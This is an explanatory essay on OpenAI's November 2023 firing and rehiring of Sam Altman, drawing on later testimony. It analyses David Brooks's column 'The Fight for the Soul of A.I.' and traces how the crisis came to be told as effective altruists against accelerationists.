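# David Brooks's "The Fight for the Soul of A.I." and the OpenAI Board Crisis

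## The firing and return of Sam Altman, and why the board acted

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had lost their seats. The crisis drew much commentary, including David Brooks's column "The Fight for the Soul of A.I.", published in The New York Times on 24 November. Commentators that week had very little evidence about the board's reasons. Most of it came out later, through a law firm's inquiry, interviews with those involved and, in May 2026, sworn testimony in a lawsuit.

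### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, benefits all of humanity. The research needed more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested about $13 billion on these terms and had no seat on the board.

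The nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI. It had a duty to the mission, not to shareholders, and OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's removal that the independent directors held no equity. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three resignations earlier in 2023 had left six directors, so four votes were enough.

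Those four votes came from Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Altman and Brockman, the chairman, held the other two seats. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing catastrophe from AI. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of its organisations. Sutskever and D'Angelo had no comparable connection. Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman with only their two votes, so their ties to effective altruism do not by themselves explain the board's decision.

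### Five days in November

The directors signed the termination on Thursday 16 November and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Around noon on Friday, Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, to a video call and read him a short statement. Within the hour, the board announced publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the directors' work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. On legal advice, they gave no example. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was supposed to stay on as an employee. He and three senior researchers quit the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had learned of the plan only moments before the board carried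 it out.

By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, had been about to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation, which would have let many employees cash out equity. Thrive paused the purchase and suggested it would go through only if Altman came back. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, who had replaced Altman, was by now working to reinstate him. The directors held firm and issued a second statement, which again gave Altman's lack of transparency as the reason for firing him. They decided to replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati texted Altman that things looked "directionally very bad". The remaining directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic,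 a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever confirmed the talks under oath, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned the proposal down.

Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, and that colleagues could join them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. One count gives 745 signatures out of 770 employees, while Field puts the total above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after reading Altman the notice of dismissal, and publicly apologised for his part. According to Fortune (2026), he later testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

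The letter proves that the board had badly misjudged its staff, but it is weaker evidence about Altman's honesty. Most signatories had not seen what the directors had seen, many stood to lose money if Altman stayed away, and some who hesitated received imploring calls from colleagues.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an inquiry into the events, which the departing directors had made a condition of leaving. Microsoft received a non-voting board observer, OpenAI told its staff. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged in court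 that he and his colleagues had also discussed fourteen possible directors, at least two of whom the Microsoft side vetoed. Nadella described these interventions as suggestions.

### What came out about the board's reasons

The day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that soon reached the press that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication with Altman, not malfeasance or the company's safety practices. At one in the morning on Monday 20 November, his first day, Shear wrote in a public post that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models. The word "specific" rules out a dispute over one model or release, but leaves room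 for a general fear that Altman was the wrong person to control a dangerous technology. "Completely different" makes that reading less plausible, because a general worry about safety would still be related to a specific one. Shear was also relying on what the people hiring him had told him, and he needed to calm employees, customers and Microsoft, who all wanted to hear that the products would continue.

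Two days later, some news reports tied the firing to Q*, an internal project on mathematical reasoning that had allegedly alarmed researchers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave other reasons when they testified.

The inquiry that Altman had accepted began on 8 December 2023, when Taylor and Summers retained the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, which attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The lawyers judged that the statement of 17 November accurately described the board's reasons. They faulted the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or hearing from Altman, but concluded that the board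 had acted within its discretion, although his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal. Altman regained his seat as a director.

OpenAI published only this summary. People involved in the inquiry have since said that the lawyers never wrote a report and briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Both men had joined the board after close conversations with Altman, and the company had good reason to want the matter closed. Some participants complained that the investigators had looked for crimes and paid little attention to Altman's record of honesty, while lawyers who worked on the inquiry called it independent and careful. Still, the summary is not a whitewash, since in it OpenAI endorsed the accusation that Altman had not been candid. Its denial of a safety motive deserves more caution, because nobody outside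 can check what the lawyers asked or how they distinguished concerns about safety from concerns about trust.

The same week, Isaac (2024) of The New York Times reported that Murati had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the firing. Her complaints had helped to remove him, yet her name came first on the letter demanding his return.

Toner gave her side publicly in May 2024. She said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI startup fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, two executives had come to the board with screenshots and other documents and described his conduct as psychological abuse.

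Toner also described a dispute over a paper she had published with two co-authors in October 2023. The paper studied how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI, and it compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman objected, and Toner alleged that he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She had since lost her seat, so she had reason to put her case strongly. McCauley, who was better placed to know, later testified that Altman had misled another director about McCauley's supposed wish to remove Toner, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Both directors objected to the alleged lie, though the dispute had begun over safety.

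The fullest documents are the memos Sutskever sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as disappearing messages in the autumn of 2023. The New Yorker described them in April 2026 as about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel records with commentary. Some of the material was photographed with a phone, apparently to keep the work off company devices. Sutskever has spoken of 52 pages, and the difference may be that there was a memo on Brockman as well as one on Altman. The memo on Altman opens with a list of behaviour that Sutskever considered a consistent pattern, starting with "Lying". No single item is damning. Altman supposedly offered two people the same job, told colleagues contradictory stories and set executives against one another. The memos also contain allegations that he deceived people about the company's safety procedures.

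### The testimony of May 2026

The directors had to testify under oath because of a lawsuit by Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor. He sued in 2024 over OpenAI's turn towards profit, asking for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. To portray Altman as untrustworthy, Musk's lawyers presented testimony from the people who had fired him or complained about him. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

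Toner said in a video deposition that there had been "no one single cause" for the firing. The directors had discussed among themselves a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Toner repeated that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media, and added that she was used to the board not being informed. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until 2023, also recalled the launch with displeasure. She has the most obvious interest in the outcome of any witness, because she works for Musk and has four children with him.

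McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and a culture in which others had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors felt they could not wait because they doubted that they were exercising real oversight of the commercial arm at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Neither she nor Toner had held equity in OpenAI as an independent director, but both had their reputations at risk. Much of Silicon Valley had called them reckless for two and a half years, which gave them a motive to describe the firing as careful and necessary.

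Sutskever had conflicting interests. He held a stake in OpenAI worth about seven billion dollars, so damage to Altman could cost him a fortune, but he also ran a competing company, Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least that long. Altman had cut back Sutskever's role in October 2023, but a grievance from that month cannot explain doubts that were already a year old. Sutskever argued that executives who lack correct information cannot reach any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI. WIRED reported that he also criticized his fellow directors for rushing, lacking experience and taking poor legal advice.

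Murati is the hardest witness to classify as for or against Altman. She said that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, was "creating chaos" and had undermined her in her job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She had raised some of this with him in a September 2022 document, which complained of constant panic and shifting priorities, and of his view that it did not matter how OpenAI reached 100 million dollars in revenue so long as it got there. Yet she described her concerns as "completely management related" and said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Toner called her "remarkably passive" after the firing and complained that she never told her staff how much her own reports had influenced the board. By 2026 Murati also had a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, which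 gives sceptics a reason to discount her criticism of Altman but does not easily explain her defence of his return.

That defence rests on what would have happened otherwise. Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She went further at a conference in June, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), saying that the company would probably have broken up without her efforts to bring Altman back. The mass resignation threat makes this believable. Her claim is relevant to whether the firing was wise, but it doesn't refute the complaints that led to it. Murati held both that Altman had misled people and that OpenAI could not survive losing him in that way.

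Altman answered the accusations in court on 12 May. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he called himself an honest and trustworthy businessman, blamed the conflict partly on "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board. He said some of the accusations were new to him. California Insider reported that he had felt betrayed and said he could have had an easier and richer life at Microsoft. He had a large stake in the case, since Musk was asking the judge to remove him. His denial also covers only an intent to deceive, whereas the statement of 17 November had accused him of a lack of candour. He could have failed to keep his directors informed without meaning to deceive them.

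### Distrust, safety and commerce

There are three common explanations of the firing: the directors distrusted Altman, disagreed with him about safety, or disagreed with him about commerce. What they did next fits distrust best. Directors who object to a policy can order a different one and dismiss the chief executive if he refuses, but these directors announced no pause in research and withdrew no product. They replaced Altman with Murati, who already led the company's research, product and safety work, and then with Shear, who said he had their backing to go on selling.

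This account also fits what the witnesses said. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati had different interests and ended the crisis on different sides, but all four said they could not rely on Altman's word. The approach to Anthropic is harder to reconcile with this account. Amodei had left OpenAI after disputes with its leadership, some of them over safety, and a board concerned only with honesty had no particular need of him. But the talks came when OpenAI was close to collapse and the directors were short of people willing to run it, so the approach may reflect desperation more than the board's original motive.

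Evidence for a commercial motive is weaker. Researchers did complain that OpenAI was putting revenue ahead of caution. After the release of GPT-4, Jan Leike, who led work on keeping future AI systems under human control, wrote to the directors that the company was putting product and revenue above everything else. Sutskever and his allies reportedly disliked Altman's attempts to raise billions for a chip venture. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reported that Zilis recalled being uneasy about a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. But Altman had disclosed his interest and did not vote on the deal. When the directors did object to something commercial, such as the startup fund, they accused him of keeping it from them.

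Safety is harder to separate from distrust, because several of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews. In December 2022, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved several features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. McCauley learned from an employee that Microsoft had released an early version of the technology in India without a required review, which Altman had not mentioned in many hours of briefings. Before the release of another model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, he told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had cleared it to skip the internal safety board. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, recounts that Murati answered "no" when asked under oath whether Altman's statement was true. She had checked with Jason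 Kwon, the general counsel, whose version did not match Altman's, and she called the difference "misalignment", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. An OpenAI representative has called the matter "not a big deal".

None of these lapses led to a known disaster, and the directors could have argued about each release on its merits if they had known the facts. That may be how WilmerHale's lawyers could rule out product safety as the cause of the firing even though Sutskever wrote at length about safety procedures in his memos. Safety still mattered, because the directors were supposed to decide, perhaps within a few years, whether OpenAI could build and release AGI without endangering people, and they would have to rely largely on what the chief executive told them. Sutskever told a fellow director that he did not think Altman should have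 his "finger on the button". Murati reported by text during the crisis that the directors did not want Altman's hand on AGI, even if every employee quit.

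## What Brooks's column says and how its argument works

David Brooks had been a New York Times columnist for two decades when OpenAI's board fired Altman. He lists his subjects on his author page as political, social and cultural trends and "the always tricky subject of moral formation", meaning how people develop their character.

Brooks's column on the crisis, The New York Times' *The Fight for the Soul of A.I.* (2023), ran two days after Altman's return and filled about a third of a page. A syndicated version, the Oman Observer's *The fight for the soul of AI* (2023), leaves out a few passages but keeps the whole argument.

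### From distrust to a "newly unleashed Altman"

Brooks opens by praising OpenAI because it was "built on distrust". He writes that its founders started a nonprofit laboratory because they did not want profit-driven commercial firms to pioneer AI. The laboratory then grew into a for-profit company under a nonprofit board, with a corporate culture somewhere in between. Brooks calls this a "fruitful contradiction" and sees the same mixture in the employees, many of whom seem to have a scientist's desire to discover, a capitalist's desire to ship products and a do-gooder's desire to do it all safely. For him, the central question in the firing and rehiring of Altman is whether an organization, or even one person, can sustain all these motives at once. He notes that Charlie Warzel had asked in The Atlantic whether the money will always win out.

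Brooks argues that the mixture might last because AI is more academic than other technology businesses. Leading figures such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are researchers first, and people at Google's parent company, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta still publish papers as professors do. He qualifies the claim with "or at least was" because so many academics had recently left for industry and the field also had the intensity of the hottest startup sectors. When he talked to researchers, he felt as if he were on an airport walkway moving at three miles an hour while theirs moved at 4,000.

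His main evidence comes from a visit to OpenAI's headquarters in May 2023. The company put out a sign-up sheet, and people came to talk to him. This impressed Brooks, who was used to technology firms offering a few executives with rehearsed answers. Many of the people he met had joined before ChatGPT made the company famous. Joanne Jang, a product manager, remembered her parents' surprise that she was leaving Google. Mark Chen, who helped create the image generator DALL-E 2, said his mother used to call every week and tell him to stop bumming around and go work at Google. Brooks concluded that money was not their main motive. He met no "tech bros", and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, described the workforce as "earnest".

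Still, Brooks recalls telling himself, "This isn't going to last," because there was too much money around and the staff, whether they knew it or not, were in a race to release products, earn revenue and be first. He also found them torn over safety. Chen had felt apprehensive on the day DALL-E 2 came out and had wondered whether the team had got the safety right. Yet everyone Brooks spoke to was dedicated to building AGI. In this passage, caution conflicts with OpenAI's founding ambition. Money is a separate pressure, and the same people feel all three.

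Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Brooks he lay awake wondering how to keep the company focused on its mission as it grew. Brooks calls this worry prescient and adds that an organization's culture is hard to build and easy to destroy. He ends by writing that "the literal safety of the world" depends on whether a "newly unleashed Altman" will preserve the fruitful contradiction or give in to the pressure to go faster.

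### A fight without two sides

Brooks does not mention effective altruism. He does not name any of the four directors who voted to fire Altman or give any of their reasons, and he describes no safety camp on the board or among the staff. He also leaves out the board's one public accusation, that Altman had not been consistently candid.

Brooks comes closest to presenting two sides in a passage about the future of AI in general. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, expects AI to make the world vastly better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, describes how it could go wrong, and Brooks finds him "equally persuasive". Neither man worked at OpenAI, and Brooks doesn't connect them to anyone who did. He doesn't choose between their views. He writes that it is "literally unknowable" whether AI leads to heaven or hell, and that his own attitude shifts with his mood.

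"Soul" suits Brooks's column much better than "fight" does, though he may not have chosen the title, since newspaper editors normally write the headlines. The column describes a struggle within one company, and sometimes within one person, between the desires to discover, to sell and to be careful. It could end badly without anyone being defeated, if people who want all three stopped caring about being careful.

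In a passage from "The Money Always Wins" quoted in NextDraft's *Sam, I Am Rehired*, Warzel wrote that OpenAI's central tension was whether to commercialise and grow in pursuit of AGI or to concentrate on the safety of its inventions. He placed Altman in the "faction" that favoured growth and thought Altman's aggressive business decisions had been a key factor in his dismissal. Brooks cites the essay but takes only its point about money, and he turns Warzel's conclusion into a question.

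Warzel was also more concrete about how the money had won. Much of Microsoft's investment was reportedly in computing power instead of cash, and the company used it as leverage to reopen negotiations. Microsoft's offer to hire Altman meant that he would either get his old job back or continue with Microsoft's full support, and the company would keep its access to OpenAI's data and intellectual property either way. If Warzel was right, the money could win in a few days without changing anyone's motives. Brooks has in mind a slower process, in which commercial pressure wears down a culture. He doesn't use Microsoft's investment in his argument, and the Oman Observer text mentions the company only in the list of firms whose researchers publish papers.

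### Culture, legal power and incentives

Brooks quotes five OpenAI employees, Jang, Chen, Yoon, Lightcap and a recruiter named Elena Chatziathanasiadou. Yoon and Chatziathanasiadou worked in personnel and recruitment, so their jobs included presenting the company as a good place to work. Brooks does not introduce any of the five as a safety researcher, and he quotes no director. Employees also volunteered through a sign-up sheet, and those with doubts about Altman had little reason to share them with a Times columnist. Such doubts existed by then, as Murati had put her complaints to Altman in writing in September 2022. That December, Altman gave the board a disputed assurance about GPT-4's safety approvals.

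Brooks defended this way of working in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *David Brooks on Audacity, AI, and the American Psyche (Live at 92NY)* (2025). He called interviewing a way of knowing as valid as a controlled experiment, though he admitted that journalists use too little data. His interviews at OpenAI are decent evidence of how employees saw themselves in May 2023, but not of why four directors acted six months later.

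They are also weak evidence about employees' financial motives. Someone who left Google for an obscure laboratory probably did not do it to get rich. But by November many employees were hoping to sell shares, and their reasons for joining OpenAI years earlier do not show how much that prospect mattered to them.

Brooks's evidence about safety has a similar gap. He reports that Chen worried on the day DALL-E 2 came out, but he gives no example of caution changing a decision. He therefore never quite shows why the contradiction is fruitful and not just uncomfortable.

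More seriously, Brooks uses "contradiction" for a legal arrangement and then, in the next sentence, for a mixture of motives. The legal arrangement did not require anybody to combine those motives, because it let a board overrule executives who were too eager to sell. Regulators are useful for much the same reason, since they are independent of the companies they regulate. But Brooks asks whether one organization or person can have "the cautious heart of a regulatory agency". He praises OpenAI for being built on distrust, yet ends up relying on Altman's good character, which the directors had just decided they could not rely on.

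Brooks gives very little space to the board's power to dismiss a chief executive, although the directors had used it a week earlier and lost the struggle that followed. That power explains the firing better than staff culture does. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, but had arguably shifted away from the corporate side by the time of the firing. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had left the board in March 2023. With a few more directors like him, the vote might have gone differently even if every employee had felt the same.

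Shear's post and a staff memo by Lightcap, whom Brooks quotes from a May interview, were already public and suggested that the board had not acted over a safety dispute. Brooks uses neither statement. He could reasonably have doubted both, but he needed to address them before claiming that the whole affair revolved around a conflict between science, commerce and caution. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) later quoted Brooks's sentence about the three desires to explain what had led to the crisis, but the May interviews are not enough to support that explanation.

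The column is much stronger as an argument about incentives. OpenAI needed revenue and was racing its competitors. Those pressures affect people whatever their intentions, so a company cannot rely on earnest staff to keep it cautious for long. This argument does not depend on why the board fired Altman. Even if the directors acted purely out of distrust, as most of the later testimony suggests, Microsoft, the investors and the employees with shares still had strong financial reasons to want him back, and they prevailed.

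Other writers reached similar conclusions without establishing the board's motives. Fortune published *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) on 21 November, before the two sides had announced a deal. The headline continues "the one with the money usually wins". In *OpenAI's drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) took Altman's dismissal and quick return as proof that a vision of disruption and uncontrolled growth now governed the future of AI. Brooks was more cautious, expecting the money to win but leaving the question open.

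This defence makes his closing question about Altman less important. If the pressure comes from competition and the need for revenue, another chief executive would face it too, and Altman's character could only speed up or slow down its effects. Brooks also doesn't say when the culture would end or what its end would look like, so a reader could take almost any later change at OpenAI as confirmation of his prediction that it would not last.

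### Brooks on AI before and after the column

Brooks usually writes about AI to explain what is special about people. *In an age of AI, major in being human* (Brooks, 2023), published that February, began with a computer-generated picture that had won a first prize at the Colorado State Fair. He expected AI to take over much mental work and push people towards the talents that only humans have. He suggested that AI may matter most for showing us what it can't do and so revealing who we are (quoted in Covenant College's *Brooks on A.I. and Being Human*).

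That July, in *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*, Brooks called himself an AI "limitationist". He thought AI would be an amazing tool but no match for human intelligence, because it has no understanding, emotions or body, and so it would not replace people or cause the upheaval others predicted. But he had just telephoned Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist he had taken for a fellow limitationist, and found him frightened. Hofstadter has long argued that intelligence means finding the essence of a complex situation, which people do mostly by analogy, and he now thought chatbots were doing this all the time. Brooks replied that they were only piggybacking on human thought. He kept his view, but held it "a lot less fervently" than a week earlier.

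Brooks spoke with Hofstadter after visiting OpenAI and before the November column, which may help explain why he sounds so uncertain about heaven and hell. This uncertainty matters to his argument because a confident limitationist would have had no reason to tie the safety of the world to Altman's conduct.

In *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't*, published eight months after the column, Brooks (2024) was optimistic again because he doubted that AI would become as powerful as its evangelists expected. He argued that AI would complement people and never replace them, since the mind is more than a computer and AI has no consciousness, moral sentiments or agency. He expected bad people to misuse it but thought most people are decent. He admitted that he did not know where AI was heading, but he no longer treated this as a reason for alarm.

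*Critique of ‘Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t’ by David Brooks* objects that Brooks names no testable capability that AI will never have. The objection is fair, because much of what he lists is inner experience, which is very hard to test for. Where he does mention something testable, such as reasoning about cause and effect, he describes a weakness that AI had at the time and gives no reason why it should be permanent.

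By 2025 Brooks was worried about what AI does to its users. He was still generally optimistic in *Junk food for the mind*, but he warned that AI tempts people with "excellence without effort". He relied on an MIT study of people writing essays. According to MIT News's summary of his account, people who used only their own brains showed the most connectivity between brain regions, those who used a search engine showed less, and those who used AI showed the least. Brooks told his readers that the sample was very small and that the study had not been peer reviewed.

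In the same month, he told Cowen that AI left him "unthreatened", although he thought it a serious threat to students who let it do their work. He also mentioned another visit to OpenAI, where somebody had said the company would create a machine that thinks like a human brain. His neuroscientist friends answered that this would be a neat trick, since they themselves don't know how human brains think. He had used a similar joke in his 2024 column. In 2023 he had been impressed by the earnestness of the people at OpenAI and worried about what money would do to them, but now he was laughing at how little they understood the mind.

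Brooks left the Times for The Atlantic early in 2026, after nearly 25 years, as Lehmann (2026) reported in a hostile article for The Nation. That June he published an Atlantic essay on who will do well in the age of AI. Political Wire's *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age* (2026) quotes its guiding principle: "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable." Brooks predicts that people who enjoy mental effort will use AI to think more, while others, perhaps most, will use it to think less. He fears this could split society into something like two species.

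In the essay he also gives up a central part of his limitationism. He writes that there will soon be entities much smarter than people, so intelligence cannot be what defines humanity. He now looks for the difference in desire, because AI does not hunger for anything. He still believes that AI will reveal what people are by what it cannot do, but in 2023 he had counted understanding and thought among the things it cannot do. His remedies are now for schools, workplaces and individual users, and he says little about the control of AI companies. Russell Moore's *Do you have what it takes to thrive* (2026), which introduces an interview with Brooks, presents his main concern as the character people ought to have, however the technology turns out.

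## How the crisis came to be told as safety against acceleration

In a 2019 email to staff, Altman wrote of "tribes" at OpenAI, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). The word does not specify how many there were. The account of exactly two camps, one afraid of AI and the other in a hurry to build and sell it, spread within days of Altman's firing. Its main statements appeared before Brooks's column, which did not sort OpenAI's people into camps.

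### Two movements and their names

Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, interviewed the journalist Karen Hao, who was writing a book about the company. She said some people had joined OpenAI to build products, and others because they believed the nonprofit could stop the commercial side if it ever had to. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 strengthened both views. People who wanted to sell the technology took the launch as proof that they could, but those who feared it saw 100 million users, some of them abusing it, and wanted to slow down. The leaders then divided too. Altman and Brockman came from start-ups and wanted to keep launching products, while Sutskever increasingly believed that superintelligence was near.

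Much of the fear came from effective altruism. Hao explains in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the book she was then writing, that the movement ranks problems partly by expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Human extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it can outrank a smaller harm that is certain. Movement-backed funding for AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. People on online forums urged members to take jobs at OpenAI and its competitor DeepMind.

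Some of this money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who credited effective altruism with his decision to get rich and give the money away. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Many people in the technology industry dropped the movement after the collapse, so it already had a bad name in Silicon Valley when OpenAI's board acted a year later.

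Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began largely as a joke at the expense of effective altruism. Julia Steinberg recounted in The Free Press that two anonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, held a late-night online conversation about technological progress in May 2022 and published a manifesto that July. They told readers to stop fighting "the thermodynamic will of the universe". They argued that life naturally expands and technology continues that expansion, so people should speed it up and let markets steer it. They also claimed that nobody can stop the acceleration, which leaves it unclear why people need to be urged to join in. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Alphabet researcher with his own computing start-up. An OpenAI employee, Will DePue, had designed the e/acc logo.

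Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose optimism Brooks mentions, became accelerationism's best-known supporter. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he named leading accelerationists as "patron saints". He also attacked "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety" as parts of a campaign against technology and life, according to Helfrich in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*.

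### From "E/acc!" to "Team Capitalism"

Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing. Lichtenberg (2023) collected this and similar posts the next day in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Beff Jezos claimed that effective altruists had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." and advised companies to choose boards friendly to e/acc. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, wanted Altman reinstated, founders and investors on the board, and the nonprofit turned into an ordinary corporation. Lichtenberg noted that nobody outside knew exactly why the board had acted, although several reports pointed to worries about AI's dangers.

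On the same Sunday, The Atlantic published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", by Hao and Charlie Warzel, who had interviewed ten current and former employees. They called the firing the culmination of a power struggle between "the company's two ideological extremes", one group that wanted rapid commercialisation and another that saw AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Goudarzi (2023) took up their account a day later in *A tale of two camps*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

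The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* labelled the two sides "doomers" and "boomers". The article also dates from 19 November, although a later version covers Microsoft's job offer of the following day. It defined doomers as people who think unchecked AI could destroy humanity and want stricter regulation, and boomers as those who play down that fear and stress the progress AI could bring. The magazine linked doomers to effective altruism and boomers to effective accelerationism, and presented OpenAI as the most dramatic case of a divide across Silicon Valley. It said Altman himself seemed to sympathise with both groups.

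Others used the labels less carefully. On NPR's *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, broadcast before Altman's return, a management editor described doomers as people who worry about malicious users, declining creativity and AI's effect on human relationships, but he did not mention extinction. That definition covers a great many people, including many who have never heard of effective altruism.

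Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, made the most direct attack on the directors' beliefs. Just after the first weekend, he wrote in The Information that their "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He attributed these beliefs to the board members in general, though only two of the four who fired Altman had known ties to the movement.

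On 22 November, with Altman back, the Times technology columnist Kevin Roose described the crisis as a fight between two visions of AI in *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, which the website Portside reprinted. In one, AI is a tool like the steam engine, which could bring prosperity and make a lot of money. In the other, it is closer to an alien life form that people must restrain before it kills them. Roose wrote, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." Axios' *How OpenAI is testing tech’s shibboleths*, published the same day, said much of the old board believed in longtermism, the strand of effective altruism most concerned with the far future. But it attributed the result to employees' substantial equity and their loyalty to Altman, who had granted it.

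By December the story had become more definite. Steinberg called the crisis "a fight over the soul of Silicon Valley" between effective altruists and accelerationists, and concluded that the accelerationists now controlled OpenAI. She relied on one unnamed source, who said that almost all the employees who had threatened to quit were of the e/acc mindset. That is weak evidence for the beliefs of more than 700 people. Hao had told Hendrix that the factions among the staff remained after Altman's return.

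The labels outlasted the crisis. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described him as the last influential leader there known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly.

### Why this version spread

The directors had left much of their decision unexplained, so others supplied explanations. Three days after Hao and Warzel had written of ideological extremes, Hao told Hendrix that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea" why the board had fired Altman. She did not know whether Sutskever had led the effort or merely delivered the message. Her interviews were good evidence that the staff had divided, but they did not show why the four directors had acted.

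The little that directors said fit the story of safety against acceleration. Sutskever told The Information that the firing was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", a remark quoted in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*. When Toner was warned that the firing could destroy OpenAI, she reportedly answered that this "would actually be consistent with the mission". Readers who knew of her connection to effective altruism could easily take this for fanaticism, but OpenAI's charter put humanity's interests above the company's survival, so a director with no interest in the movement could have given the same answer.

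Journalists could also look up Toner's and McCauley's affiliations much more easily than they could find out what Altman had told the board. Effective altruism was already notorious because of FTX, and e/acc was an opposing movement with a matching name. The dispute over who had said what to whom about safety reviews had no familiar labels like these, and outsiders knew almost nothing about it.

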